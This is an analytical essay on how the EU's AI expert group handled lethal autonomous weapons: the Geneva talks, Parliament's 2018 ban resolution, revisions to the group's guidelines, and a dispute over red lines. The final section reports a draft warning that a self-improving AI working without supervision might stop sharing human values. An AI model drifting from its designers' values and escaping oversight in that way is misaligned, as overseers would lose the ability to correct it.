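# The EU High-Level Expert Group on AI and Lethal Autonomous Weapons

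## The expert group, autonomous weapons and the European Parliament's 2018 call for a ban

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) advised the European Commission on AI ethics and policy. In 2019 it listed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) among its "critical concerns", backed a European Parliament resolution calling for an international ban on them, and then asked the EU to support international restrictions. It did not go as far as calling them a red line, meaning a use of AI that no benefit could justify.

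The Commission, the EU's executive, set up the group in June 2018 with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. It asked them for ethics guidelines for AI and recommendations on policy and investment. Both documents were advisory, so the Commission was free to ignore them, and neither the Parliament nor the member states had to respond. The Commission also had little power of its own to act on advice about weapons, because national governments decide most of what the EU does about arms.

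### What makes a weapon autonomous

LAWS are weapons that, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Selecting and attacking are the "critical functions"; navigation is not one. The University of Pretoria's *UP Law research underpins resolution by European Parliament to ban killer robots* (2018) explains that with an armed drone, a person in a remote location still decides to use deadly force. Such a drone is therefore outside the definition, even if it flies itself to the area.

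*Contested views* (Badell and Schmitt, 2022), a study of European positions that draws on interviews with diplomats and officials, points to a weapon in Libya in March 2020 that was designed to attack without human control. It cites a UN report on a system that could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Without that connection, nobody can approve the target or call off the strike. The quotation describes how the weapon was meant to work, so it is better evidence that such systems exist than that one has killed anybody.

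The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the body of states that discusses these weapons in Geneva. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) gives its delegates' reason for looking at two critical functions, choosing and striking targets, and not at how autonomous the whole machine is. A highly autonomous machine may have little or no autonomy in those functions, while a machine mostly under human direction may choose and strike targets by itself. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and scholars, also favoured this focus in an August 2018 statement, which credited the Red Cross with the approach (ICRAC, 2018).

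Close-in weapon systems fire at incoming targets automatically, within clearly defined parameters, and delegates could not agree whether their mandate covered these systems. Some thought that no existing weapon was under discussion, while others thought that LAWS already existed. States had no agreed definition of LAWS in 2018. The report of the 2026 talks contains a characterisation, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

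Many states preferred to start with the human role, using the standard of "meaningful human control", which requires a person to have real influence over the use of force. The British NGO Article 36 proposed the term, and Badell and Schmitt credit it with getting the talks past a deadlock over the meaning of autonomy. France objected that "meaningful" was imprecise. Germany, which chaired the meetings in 2015 and 2016, tried to satisfy both sides with the phrase "appropriate human judgment and involvement".

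GGE delegates identified several stages at which people can exercise control, from research and testing through deployment to the moment when an operator can abort an attack. The Netherlands considered good programming before deployment sufficient, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018). A government that takes this view can say a weapon is under human control even if campaigners for a ban would call it autonomous.

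### The Geneva talks in 2018

The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which aims to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or affect civilians indiscriminately. The subject first came up in the UN Human Rights Council. In 2013 France, with support from the EU's delegation in Geneva, suggested moving it to the CCW. Informal meetings began in 2014, and in 2016 states established the GGE.

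The move mattered because a single country can block a proposal in the CCW, even if every other country accepts it. The CCW's rules allow majority votes on documents, Badell and Schmitt note, but its members by tradition act by consensus, and the GGE's mandate for 2018 explicitly required it. Human Rights Watch (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that have most notably used the consensus practice to stop proposals for treaty negotiations.

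By 2018 governments had formed three camps. Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States held that existing humanitarian law was enough, and Russia said it would withdraw if the talks turned to negotiating new rules, whether binding or voluntary. France and Germany proposed a political declaration without legal force, which Germany saw as a step towards new law and France saw as the end of the process. The United Kingdom was still in the EU, so all three camps included EU members. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN seeks to retain human control over force* records that in April 2018 France and the United Kingdom joined Israel, Russia and the United States in explicitly rejecting treaty negotiations.

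Eighty-eight states attended the August session, which ran into an unofficial sixth day. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* describes the negotiations as gruelling. At 1.15 in the morning, delegates approved a report whose only recommendation was to continue the existing mandate. They also affirmed ten "possible guiding principles", none of which prohibits a weapon. One is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines. Another is that policy should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.

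The EU spoke at that session on behalf of all its members. In *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2018), the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, excluded automated, remotely operated and teleoperated systems from LAWS and conceded that a working definition would be hard to agree on. In a companion statement on military applications, the EEAS called the CCW the relevant forum, insisted that humans must remain in control of the development, deployment and use of AI in weapons, and asked that the talks not hold back civilian research. The EEAS did not call for a ban or a treaty in either statement.

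This caution follows from the EU's decision-making rules. Arms control falls under the common foreign and security policy, on which governments in the Council must decide unanimously, so the EU delegation in Geneva could say only what all 28 member states accepted. Austria was campaigning for a ban and France opposed one, but they could agree on the need for human control and respect for international law. The EU has more say over spending through the European Defence Fund, but the fund's rules do not stop a member state from paying for autonomous weapons out of its national budget.

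### The resolution of 12 September 2018

Less than two weeks after the August session, the European Parliament went well beyond the governments' position in a resolution adopted by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Its members had already called for a ban in February 2014, in a resolution on armed drones that 534 of them supported. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe* reports that they did so again in July 2018, by a narrower 390 votes to 103, with 110 abstentions.

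Parliament made two main demands of the member states, the Council and Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. It wanted a common position on LAWS before the CCW's annual meeting in November 2018. The position was to secure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapon systems, "including during deployment" (quoted in Conn, 2018, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*). That phrase appears to exclude the Dutch view that good programming beforehand provides enough control. Parliament also urged governments to work towards "international negotiations on a legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems". Governments could have met the first demand without the second by agreeing on human control and leaving open what form any rules would take.

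The technology news site Verdict called the resolution "non-binding", and a Council note lists it among the European Parliament resolutions that governments were only invited to take note of. Parliament had more leverage over spending, where it legislates jointly with the Council. It signalled that it would take the same stance on the future European Defence Fund as it had in March 2018 on an earlier defence programme. The Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018) shows that the resolution's sponsors explicitly aimed to keep the fund's money out of autonomous weapons.

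Mogherini had addressed Parliament the day before the vote. The EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018) summarises her position in four points: international law applies to all weapons, humans must decide on lethal force, the CCW is the right forum, and policy should leave civilian research alone. The EEAS presents the resolution as reflecting this position. The resolution does reflect it on human control, but it also calls for a treaty to prohibit LAWS, which is not among the four points.

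The EU had no common position when the CCW held its annual meeting in November. According to the EEAS, the EU welcomed the guiding principles at the meeting and supported further work on recommendations and options. Badell and Schmitt conclude that Parliament's resolution did not change how the EU delegation in Geneva or the national missions acted.

### Two rival motions and a joint text

The adopted resolution was a compromise. Parltrack (2018), a database of parliamentary records, lists seven motions behind it. Two of them show how far apart the negotiators' positions were. Gahler, Preda and colleagues (2018), in *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, tabled the text of the European People's Party (EPP), the large centre-right group. Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues (2018), in *Ontwerpresolutie over autonome wapensystemen*, tabled the text of the Greens/EFA, who had started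 the initiative.

| | EPP motion | Greens/EFA motion | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems of concern | Weapons designed to modify their own logic, disregard their tasking and change their rules of engagement | Weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human intervention | Weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets |
| Common position | Yes, with no date | Yes, before November 2018 | Yes, before November 2018 |
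| Prohibition | Not requested | International ban | Negotiations on a binding prohibition |
| Strategic danger | Loss of a technological edge | Arms race | Arms race |

The EPP's definition would have left very little to regulate. It covered only weapons "specifically designed" to do all three things in the first row without human interaction, and an army seems unlikely to want a weapon that disregards orders. Going by the description above, the munition in Libya would not have qualified, because a machine that selects its own targets but follows its programming meets none of the three conditions. The group's test for meaningful control was also easy to pass, since an operator only had to be able to change the system's task or break off an engagement, and no human had to choose the target.

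In other respects the EPP text was close to what EU governments had already agreed. It said that fully autonomous lethal weapons did not yet exist and that remotely operated systems were not LAWS, which follows almost word for word the position the EU took in Geneva in April. The EEAS's *Group of Governmental Experts Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2018) records that position. If Parliament had adopted the EPP text, it would largely have endorsed the governments' position and asked them to formalise it.

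The joint text took its definition, deadline and prohibition from the Greens/EFA side. The European Parliament's own summary, *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), contains neither the EPP's three-part definition nor its warning about technology. It keeps the EPP motion's point that no weapon then used by EU forces was a LAWS, but does not extend this to allied forces as the EPP did. The Greens/EFA also compromised. They had wanted to prevent research into such weapons as well as their development and production, but Parliament's press release, reprinted in the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *European Parliament calls for killer robot ban* (2018), mentions only development and production.

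Parliament described the systems under development as ranging from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines that decide whom to fight. If such missiles count as autonomous weapons, the assurance that EU forces operate no such weapons is not obviously right, unless a soldier's choice of when and where to fire counts as control over the target.

### The argument about a technological edge

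In the fifth paragraph of their motion, Gahler and colleagues warned that "too many self-imposed restrictions" could lose Europe a technological edge and give others an advantage on the battlefield if other major powers did not accept similar rules. In the debate on 11 September, other members also raised the security risk of a ban that others did not adopt, and some feared that legislation could slow research on AI for everyday use, as Psaledakis (2018) reported for Reuters.

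Supporters of the ban replied that they were not asking Europe to disarm alone. Bodil Valero, the Greens/EFA's spokesperson on security policy, whom Psaledakis quotes, said that autonomous weapons "must be banned internationally", and a treaty that also binds rivals takes no relative advantage away from its members. Supporters also replied that the edge would not last. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, drew on Cold War experience and the military use of remotely controlled systems to argue that autonomous weapons would spread easily and set off an arms race, making crises less stable and escalation more likely. If they are right, a country that gets ahead will soon face the same weapons in other hands and be less safe than before. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who helped to organise open letters against the weapons, made the political case to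 Conn that a few nations should not be able to hold the world hostage and start such a race.

These replies only partly answer the EPP. Its warning applied if other powers refused to take part, and in 2018 the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea were refusing, in a forum where any one of them could block a treaty. The benefits of a universal ban do not establish what Europe should do without one. However, the resolution itself imposed little unilateral restraint. It asked for negotiations, which did not require Europe to give up any weapons, and the one restriction that the EU could adopt by itself, on its defence funds, did not affect national programmes. The EPP's objection applies more strongly to a European ban without a treaty, which Parliament had not requested.

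## What the group wrote about autonomous weapons in 2018 and 2019

The AI HLEG first published a view on autonomous weapons three months after Parliament's vote, in a draft of its ethics guidelines dated 18 December 2018. It revised the passage for the final guidelines of 8 April 2019 and addressed the subject again in its policy recommendations of 26 June 2019. In both versions of the guidelines, the group sided with Parliament but did not call for a ban itself. In June it asked for restrictions and a debate about a moratorium, which was less than Parliament wanted.

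### The draft and the final guidelines compared

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) contains a single paragraph on LAWS, section 5.4. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes the revision in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Over 500 commenters responded to the draft within six weeks, and officials from the member states gave feedback in January 2019. Agence Europe's *Prudent guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* lists lethal weapons among the most controversial questions at that stage, and AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* attributes the softening of the guidelines to industry.

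| Point | Draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | LAWS can operate without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets | Absent |
| Accountability | Humans must remain accountable for all casualties | Absent |
| Systems under development | From missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines that decide whom to fight | Same |
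| Arms race | "Can lead" to an uncontrollable one | "Could lead" to one |
| Loss of control, malfunction | Both named as concerns | Same |
| Possible benefit | LAWS can reduce collateral damage | Absent |
| Parliament's resolution | The group stands with it | Same |
| Place in the document | Chapter on ethical purpose | Closing part with examples |
| Notice that members disagreed | Above the list of concerns | Absent |

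The group took much of the paragraph from Parliament's resolution. The description of the range of systems under development closely follows the resolution's wording, as does the phrase "selecting and attacking individual targets" in the draft's opening sentence. The group made one small change in that sentence. Parliament defined LAWS as weapons without meaningful human control, but the group wrote that they "can operate" without it, which would also cover a weapon with an autonomous mode that its operators rarely switch on.

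Dropping that sentence mattered mainly because it removed the standard of meaningful human control, which appears nowhere else in the passage. The definition was also dropped, but the group still endorsed a resolution that contains one. The remaining concern is about military settings in which people give up control "almost entirely". An operator might have a few seconds to approve each target a machine proposes, and no way to check it. Many supporters of the standard would deny that this is meaningful control, but the operator can still refuse, so people have not given up control almost entirely.

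The sentence on accountability was the only one in the paragraph in which the group set its own rule, and removing it clearly weakened the position. States at the Geneva talks had affirmed in 2018 that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* shows that they kept this principle the following year. On this point, the final passage therefore contains less than Russia and the United States had accepted. The group's sentence had gone further than the Geneva principle because it covered every casualty, not only the decision to use a weapon. The word "accountability" still appears in the summary of what Parliament wanted, but only as one of several questions for governments to address.

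By contrast, dropping the sentence on collateral damage removed the passage's only argument in the weapons' favour. A government that wanted to keep the weapons could have quoted that sentence in Geneva as the view of the EU's own experts. The switch from "can lead" to "could lead" is the least important change, as both verbs describe a possibility.

Neither version contains the word "ban" or "prohibit". The group pledged to stand with a resolution that called for a treaty prohibiting LAWS, so Agence Europe reported in April that the guidelines supported a binding instrument to ban them. But the group's summary of the resolution was milder than the original. It combined Parliament's two demands, a common position and negotiations on a prohibition, into a "common legally binding position" on questions such as human control and oversight. A government that wanted to regulate the weapons but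 keep them could accept that description. The group also supported "all related efforts on LAWS", which could include the non-binding declaration that France and Germany had proposed.

### The passage's new place in the guidelines

In the draft, the list of critical concerns came at the end of the chapter on ethical purpose, directly after the rights and principles that the group wanted developers to respect. The group introduced the list as areas where the use of AI might breach that purpose, and in the chapter's key guidance it told readers to "remain vigilant for areas of critical concern". By April the group had moved the list to the end of the document and removed the line about vigilance from the key guidance. Smuha describes this last section as giving examples of beneficial opportunities and of concerns, including covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and LAWS.

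This was a demotion, because a developer could go through all the working parts of the final guidelines (four ethical principles, seven requirements derived from them, and a list of questions for organisations to assess their own systems) without reaching the passage on weapons. However, the draft had not told developers what to do about weapons either. On covert AI systems, the group wrote that developers should make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and on citizen scoring, it wanted them to build in a way to opt out. In the paragraph on LAWS, the group supported a resolution addressed to governments but gave developers no comparable advice, although the document was meant mainly for practitioners.

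Above the list in the December draft, the group reported "lively discussions" and wrote that members had not agreed on how far the areas below raised concerns. This notice covered the whole list, so it does not show how many members objected to the paragraph on weapons, or whether they found it too strong or too weak. The final April guidelines have only a general reservation, on the first page, that members do not necessarily agree with every statement. Smuha explains that the group adopted the document as a whole by consensus. Each member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but none did. The April passage therefore has stronger formal support than the December one, although a signature on a long document is weak evidence of what a member thought about one paragraph near its end.

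After commenters asked what to do when principles conflict, the group also added a rule on trade-offs that could have mattered more to LAWS than any edit to the passage itself. In a part of the guidelines that Smuha quotes, the group wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and nobody may balance them against other goods. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the use of an AI system "should not proceed in that form". A common objection to autonomous weapons is that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates that person's dignity. Anyone who accepts this objection can derive a prohibition from the group's rule, but the group did not make the connection.

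### Civilian deaths, accountability and escalation

The deleted claim about collateral damage is worth considering because it is the main humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons. The draft's example was "saving selectively children". TRENDS's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* makes the same argument more generally, saying that an autonomous system, unlike simpler automated machines, might be able to tell civilians from combatants and so avoid attacking civilians by mistake. A machine also does not fear for its life, so its designers can have it hold fire when a frightened soldier might shoot.

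Global Issues' *The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines* (2019) gives the standard reply. Humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military advantage. Both judgements depend heavily on context, which the article calls "exactly what algorithms are really bad at". That was a fairer description of AI in 2019 than it is now. Recognising a child in a camera image is largely a matter of perception, which has improved a great deal. Proportionality is harder to judge because a target's value depends on the commander's plans and alternatives, which a weapon's sensors can't detect. Still, this objection is to what machines can do at a given time, so it weakens as they improve and is a poor basis for a permanent ban.

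A better reply is that most of the benefit does not require autonomy. Software that recognises children could warn an operator or block a strike, while a person still chooses the target. The argument supports LAWS over such software only where a human cannot be involved in time, for example when the enemy is jamming communications or an attack is over in seconds. Total harm also depends on how often armies use a weapon. If civilian deaths per attack fell by half but the number of attacks tripled, total civilian deaths would rise by 50%.

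*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) goes further. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and cause no more civilian casualties than conventional war. It calls this assumption optimistic and still finds a serious danger to stability between states. Starting a war is politically easier when an army can attack without risking its own soldiers, and more precise weapons may make the decision easier still.

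The evidence since 2019 partly supports the group's concern about an arms race, which Altmann and Sauer had shared. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) reviews systems that armed forces have already deployed, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that the number of autonomous weapons systems continues to rise. An arms race would be expected to produce such growth, but the growth does not establish that the race is "uncontrollable" or, as the group also wrote, "historically unprecedented", which is a strong claim given the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. The 2025 paper adds that governments seeking a military advantage may restrict the movement of AI researchers and their work. The group did not mention this risk, although it was directly relevant to its interests.

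Accountability is a weaker argument for a ban than it appears. The argument is that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap": if one kills civilians in a way that neither its commander nor its programmers intended or could have foreseen, it may be unfair to blame any of them, and punishing the machine is pointless. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus examines this argument and two others, that the weapons violate human dignity and that they replace human agency with artificial agency. He considers autonomous weapons problematic at present, but concludes that some of these arguments fail to show a moral difference between them and more established weapons. Landmines, for example, raise a similar problem, because the soldier who lays one does not know who will step on it.

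The draft's sentence on accountability was compatible with using LAWS, because an army could satisfy it by holding a named commander responsible for everything a weapon does. Commanders would then have a strong reason not to release weapons whose behavior they could not predict. The sentence therefore had some practical value as a condition on the use of LAWS, but not as a reason to prohibit them.

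Malfunction is the concern most open to a technical solution. The group objected to settings in which the risks of malfunction are "not addressed", which implies that they could be. Elsewhere in the draft it wrote that more autonomous systems need more extensive testing and stricter governance. But weapons are harder to test than most products, because an enemy will try to create conditions the testers did not anticipate, and every copy of the software will share any fault. In a crisis, the other side might also mistake a faulty strike for a deliberate one and retaliate. The risk of such escalation is the strongest argument against the weapons, since greater accuracy does not remove it. The final passage kept this part of the argument.

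### The recommendations of 26 June 2019

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had a different audience. Its introduction addressed 33 recommendations to EU institutions and member states, which, unlike developers, were in a position to act on weapons.

The group recommended monitoring and restricting the development of automated lethal weapons, including cyber-attack tools that could have lethal effects. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by an organisation whose founders helped to write the original document, condenses this to "Monitor and restrict the development of automated lethal (cyber) weapons". COMECE's *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges* reports, on behalf of the EU's Catholic bishops, that the group also wanted member states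 to take part in the international debate on restricting such weapons. The group also invited military and civilian scientists and AI experts to join a debate on a possible moratorium on developing offensive LAWS.

In one respect this was broader than anything in the guidelines. Parliament's definition focuses on individual targets, so it fits missiles and drones better than malicious code, even code that kills patients by cutting the power to a hospital. "Automated" is also a wider term than "autonomous", though the group probably used the two words loosely. Read literally, it wanted restrictions on weapons that the EU had just excluded from the discussion, because the EU's diplomats had told the Geneva talks that automated systems were not LAWS.

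On the central question, the group asked for less than the treaty Parliament wanted. It called only for a debate on whether to have a moratorium on developing autonomous weapons. A moratorium may be temporary, and states can let it lapse. This one would have covered only development, so an army that already had such weapons could have kept using them.

The word "offensive" narrows the proposal further. Some exception for defence is reasonable, and Parliament had made one for systems built to protect forces and populations from incoming missiles, munitions and aircraft. That exception depends on what the weapon is designed to stop. "Offensive" could instead refer to a state's purpose in using a weapon, and few states describe their own purposes as offensive. The Israeli-made Harop, which TRENDS classes as a fully autonomous loitering munition, can search an area and strike what it finds. An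 invading army could use it to clear a path, and the defending country could use it against the invader's launchers. A moratorium limited to offensive weapons would need a definition of "offensive" that both countries accepted, and the group did not supply one.

Several points support a more generous reading of the June text. A moratorium is easier to agree on than a permanent ban, particularly under the CCW's consensus practice, and a halt in development would stop new weapons before armies came to depend on them. The group had not withdrawn its support for Parliament's resolution, and it presented the recommendations as building on the guidelines. Smuha also points out that the group called for the EU to explore binding regulation of the critical concerns listed in April. LAWS were on that list, but the EU had limited powers over weapons, so binding regulation was much more realistic for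 citizen scoring.

The group recommended an outright ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals, the first item in ALLAI's summary, but used the verb "restrict" for weapons. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that the experts "speak out against" mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the rating of citizens, as if the group had taken the same position on each.

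The group also called for red lines to be defined in dialogue with stakeholders. *An EU Approach to AI*, an analysis by the Dublin think tank IIEA, links this request to the protection of fundamental rights and the EU's founding values, and notes that the group cautioned against excessive regulation in the same document. The campaign group Access Now, in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, welcomed the call for specific criteria but complained that the recommendations as a whole put the rapid uptake of AI ahead of precaution. The group made no recommendation of its own to ban LAWS outright, as it had for mass-scale scoring, and left open whether LAWS crossed a red line.

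## The dispute inside the group over red lines

Some members had wanted the group to settle that question in the guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of drawing up red lines. Metzinger says industry members then got the idea removed. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who also sat in the group, agrees.

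### The workshops and the list

Metzinger and Pachl spoke to the German news site netzpolitik.org, whose article AlgorithmWatch republished in English. Metzinger said that he and Bergmann held several workshops and listed things that nobody in Europe should do with AI, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. If the article's wording is exact, the entry on weapons was stricter than Parliament's resolution, which the Greens/EFA had failed to extend to research.

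According to Metzinger, the industry members pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed from the whole document, and the word "non-negotiable" was removed as well. Pachl said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had made sure that AI was presented favourably and that the term "red lines" disappeared. Digitaleurope is a trade association whose 65 corporate members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment when Netzpolitik.org asked her about this.

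Metzinger had already complained about the loss of the red lines before the guidelines came out. In his slides of March 2019, which are on the European Parliament's website, he lists red lines among the things the guidelines should contain and then notes, "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more." He also calls the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated", but does not describe how the group came to drop the red lines.

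### When the term disappeared

The group dropped the "Red Lines" heading earlier than these accounts might suggest. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, mentions an earlier, leaked draft with a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the draft that the group published on 18 December 2018, the list appeared under "critical concerns" instead. The public consultation had not yet begun, so it cannot explain the change. According to Smuha, the group met on 13 and 14 December. It may have made the change then, but she does not say so.

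The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* retain a trace of the older purpose in the introduction to the list, which calls for "due care" about "what should not be done with AI".

This dating is consistent with Metzinger's account in the article, which gives no date for the deletion. But it means that the changes to the weapons passage between December and April, such as the removal of the sentence on human control, were a separate step that pressure against the term "red lines" does not explain. Freshfields also does not say whether the leaked list included weapons. The evidence that weapons were once a red line is Metzinger's description of the workshops.

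### What a red line would have meant for weapons

Suppose a European company is developing a drone that selects and attacks targets by itself, and tests suggest it would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. If autonomous weapons are a red line, the company should stop regardless of the test results. If they are a critical concern, the company should take the risks of malfunction and escalation seriously, but it can weigh them against the lives saved, record its reasons and continue. The draft's sentence about reducing collateral damage made sense only under the second approach, because there is no need to list the benefits of weapons that are already ruled out.

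There are reasonable arguments for preferring "critical concern" to "red line". A red line needs a precise definition, whereas a critical concern can stay vague because nothing follows from it automatically. To define a red line, the group would have had to decide whether it covered a ship's automatic defence gun, which governments in Geneva had failed to do. However, Parliament had written both a definition and an exception for missile defence, so the difficulty could be overcome.

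The guidelines were voluntary, so neither term would have bound the drone's maker. A red line would have been useful mainly to others, such as Austrian diplomats, who could have quoted it in Geneva, and members of Parliament, who could have done the same in negotiations over the European Defence Fund.

The group's rule on trade-offs still treated human dignity as absolute, so Metzinger overstated the loss when he told netzpolitik.org that the document contained no more non-negotiable ethical principles. He concedes in his own slides that there can be situations with no ethically acceptable trade-off. However, the group did not rule out any application by name. This omission matters a great deal for weapons, because governments can all endorse dignity while disagreeing about whether autonomous killing violates it.

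### Half the seats

Netzpolitik.org counted 23 company representatives among the 52 members, from firms such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. With the trade associations, industry had 26 seats. Only four members were experts in ethics, ten represented consumer and civil rights organisations, and none was an academic expert on data protection. Pachl thought industry dominated the group too much. The software company SAP, for example, had its own AI expert in the group, belonged to Digitaleurope, and had the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, on its supervisory board.

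Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now, another member, made the same complaint in *Laying down the law on AI*, an Access Now article she wrote with a colleague. The article refers to a "majority of business representatives", which is a slight exaggeration if netzpolitik.org's count of 26 is right, since that is exactly half the group. Hidvegi and her colleague also praised the guidelines for basing ethical principles on fundamental rights, which they thought should make the principles easier to turn into law later. Molavi (2019), in a journal article on the guidelines, likewise questioned the group's diversity and argued that effective red lines were needed.

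Smuha, who coordinated the group and so had a stake in its reputation, gives the fullest defence. The members came from 28 countries, and 44% of the experts were women. She argues that companies belonged in the group because they would have to put voluntary guidelines into practice. Her main argument is that the group worked by consensus, so no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the others.

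This responds well to the fear that industry might outvote everyone else, but poorly to Metzinger's complaint that industry kept red lines out. Under a consensus rule, a few determined members can be enough to stop a prohibition, as in the CCW. The group's rules provided for a vote if consensus failed, but even then, 26 members voting together could have denied the other side a majority, although they could not have won one themselves. Industry therefore had enough seats to prevent a red line, which makes Metzinger's account plausible but does not prove it.

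### The charge of ethics washing

More broadly, Metzinger accused companies of using the debate for "ethics washing", which his slides define as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Wagner had already used the term in a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Metzinger argued that the longer companies keep a debate going, the longer they can operate without laws that disrupt their business. He accused politicians of sometimes doing the same.

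He criticised the guidelines in an op-ed for *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. In the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also dismisses the phrase "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense, arguing that only people can be trustworthy, and sees the ethics debate as decoration for a large investment strategy.

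He has some support from Netzpolitik.org, which reports that the group interrupted its work on legislation in November 2018 because it feared that the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time. The delay benefited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, but the article does not allege that Digitaleurope asked for it. The work resumed in time for the recommendations of June 2019.

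Smuha replies that critics of the guidelines' voluntary status were blaming the wrong people, since the Commission had asked for a non-binding text. When commenters on the draft raised ethics washing, the group set up a small legal task force to separate the text's legal duties from its ethical ones. The final guidelines state that they are not meant to replace or deter regulation. Smuha adds that many EU laws already applied to AI and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days.

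Smuha's argument is more convincing about AI in general. A group that existed to prevent regulation is unlikely to have asked the EU to explore binding rules eleven weeks after publishing its guidelines. Neither side's argument applies well to weapons. Existing EU laws on data protection or product safety do little to restrain an army, so Smuha's reassurance does not help. But companies also had no EU law on autonomous weapons to delay by talking about ethics in Brussels, because the EU was not preparing one and the negotiations that mattered were in Geneva.

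Other members defended the result. Renda (2019), in *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence*, called the guidelines "extremely ambitious" because organisations would test the principles in a large pilot exercise instead of just reading a list of them. Bonefeld-Dahl, in Digitaleurope's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), called the outcome a breakthrough for a very diverse group and said she believed strongly in trying policies out. Testing is a sensible way to improve a checklist for software developers, but it is little help in deciding whether anyone should build autonomous weapons.

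Times Higher Education reported a different kind of reply from outside the group. Metzinger had criticised the Technical University of Munich for accepting $7.5 million from Facebook to found a centre for AI ethics. The centre's head, Christoph Lütge, answered that even if a company's motives are open to question, "what counts for ethics is the outcome".

The guidelines turned out quite well, even in Metzinger's opinion. He called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also "the best in the world on the subject", and said that the United States and China had nothing comparable. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes him as praising their basis in European values while lamenting that the substance on concrete applications and long-term risks "has been destroyed". The two judgements are compatible because the standard of such texts in 2019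 was not high.

Metzinger thought only the next Commission could realistically set red lines. A year later, two of the group's ethicists complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

### The separate quarrel over long-term risks

Metzinger also lost an argument about the distant future, which had little to do with weapons. In the December draft, the section after the one on LAWS covered artificial consciousness, machines that make moral judgements and act on them, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. The group conceded that such developments might be very unlikely, but argued that the potential harm was great enough to justify research into the risks. The group warned in a footnote that a self-improving system might stop sharing human values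 even if its designers had built them in carefully.

The section included a notice that members found it "highly controversial". Netzpolitik.org reports that two academics in the group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in. The article includes no response from either, and Smuha does not mention a threat. But she confirms the quarrel, which lasted until the final hour of the last meeting before the group adopted the guidelines. By her account, most members accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they disagreed on whether AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks. Haggstrom, who had helped Metzinger draft text towards the end, writes that the group did not use it.

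In the final guidelines, the group kept only a footnote saying that some members took these risks seriously and many others considered them unrealistic. The sceptics had a reasonable case at the time because, as the draft acknowledged, all AI in 2018 was specialised for particular tasks. That is no longer true, and Metzinger's side of the argument looks considerably stronger now.

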